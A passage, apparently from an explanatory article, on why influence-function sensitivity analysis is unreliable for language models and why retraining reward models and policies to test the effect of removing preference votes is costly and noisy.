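Sensitivity analysis also assumes that the solution is optimal. A linear programming solver can prove this by finding a dual solution with the same value, but nobody can prove it for a large neural network. The influence formula needs a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. To apply it to language models, researchers add a constant to the curvature, restrict the calculation to a small part of the network and approximate the rest. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used only 0.12 percent of their model's parameters. Min and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure the error of their approximation, because the exact calculation is infeasible for models of this size.

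Huang and colleagues could trust their result because they refitted the scores without the two votes. Doing the same for a policy means retraining the reward model and then the policy. In Ono and colleagues' experiments, one step of standard training for the 1-billion-parameter summarizer took 7.54 seconds on eight graphics processors, so a run of 2,000 steps takes about four hours. Testing 100 sets of votes would take more than two weeks, even for a model far smaller than commercial ones. Random variation between runs adds to the time needed. Three runs of standard training that differed only in their random seed had win rates with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. An analyst who removed ten votes, retrained once and saw the win rate move by 3 points could not tell whether the votes had caused the change.
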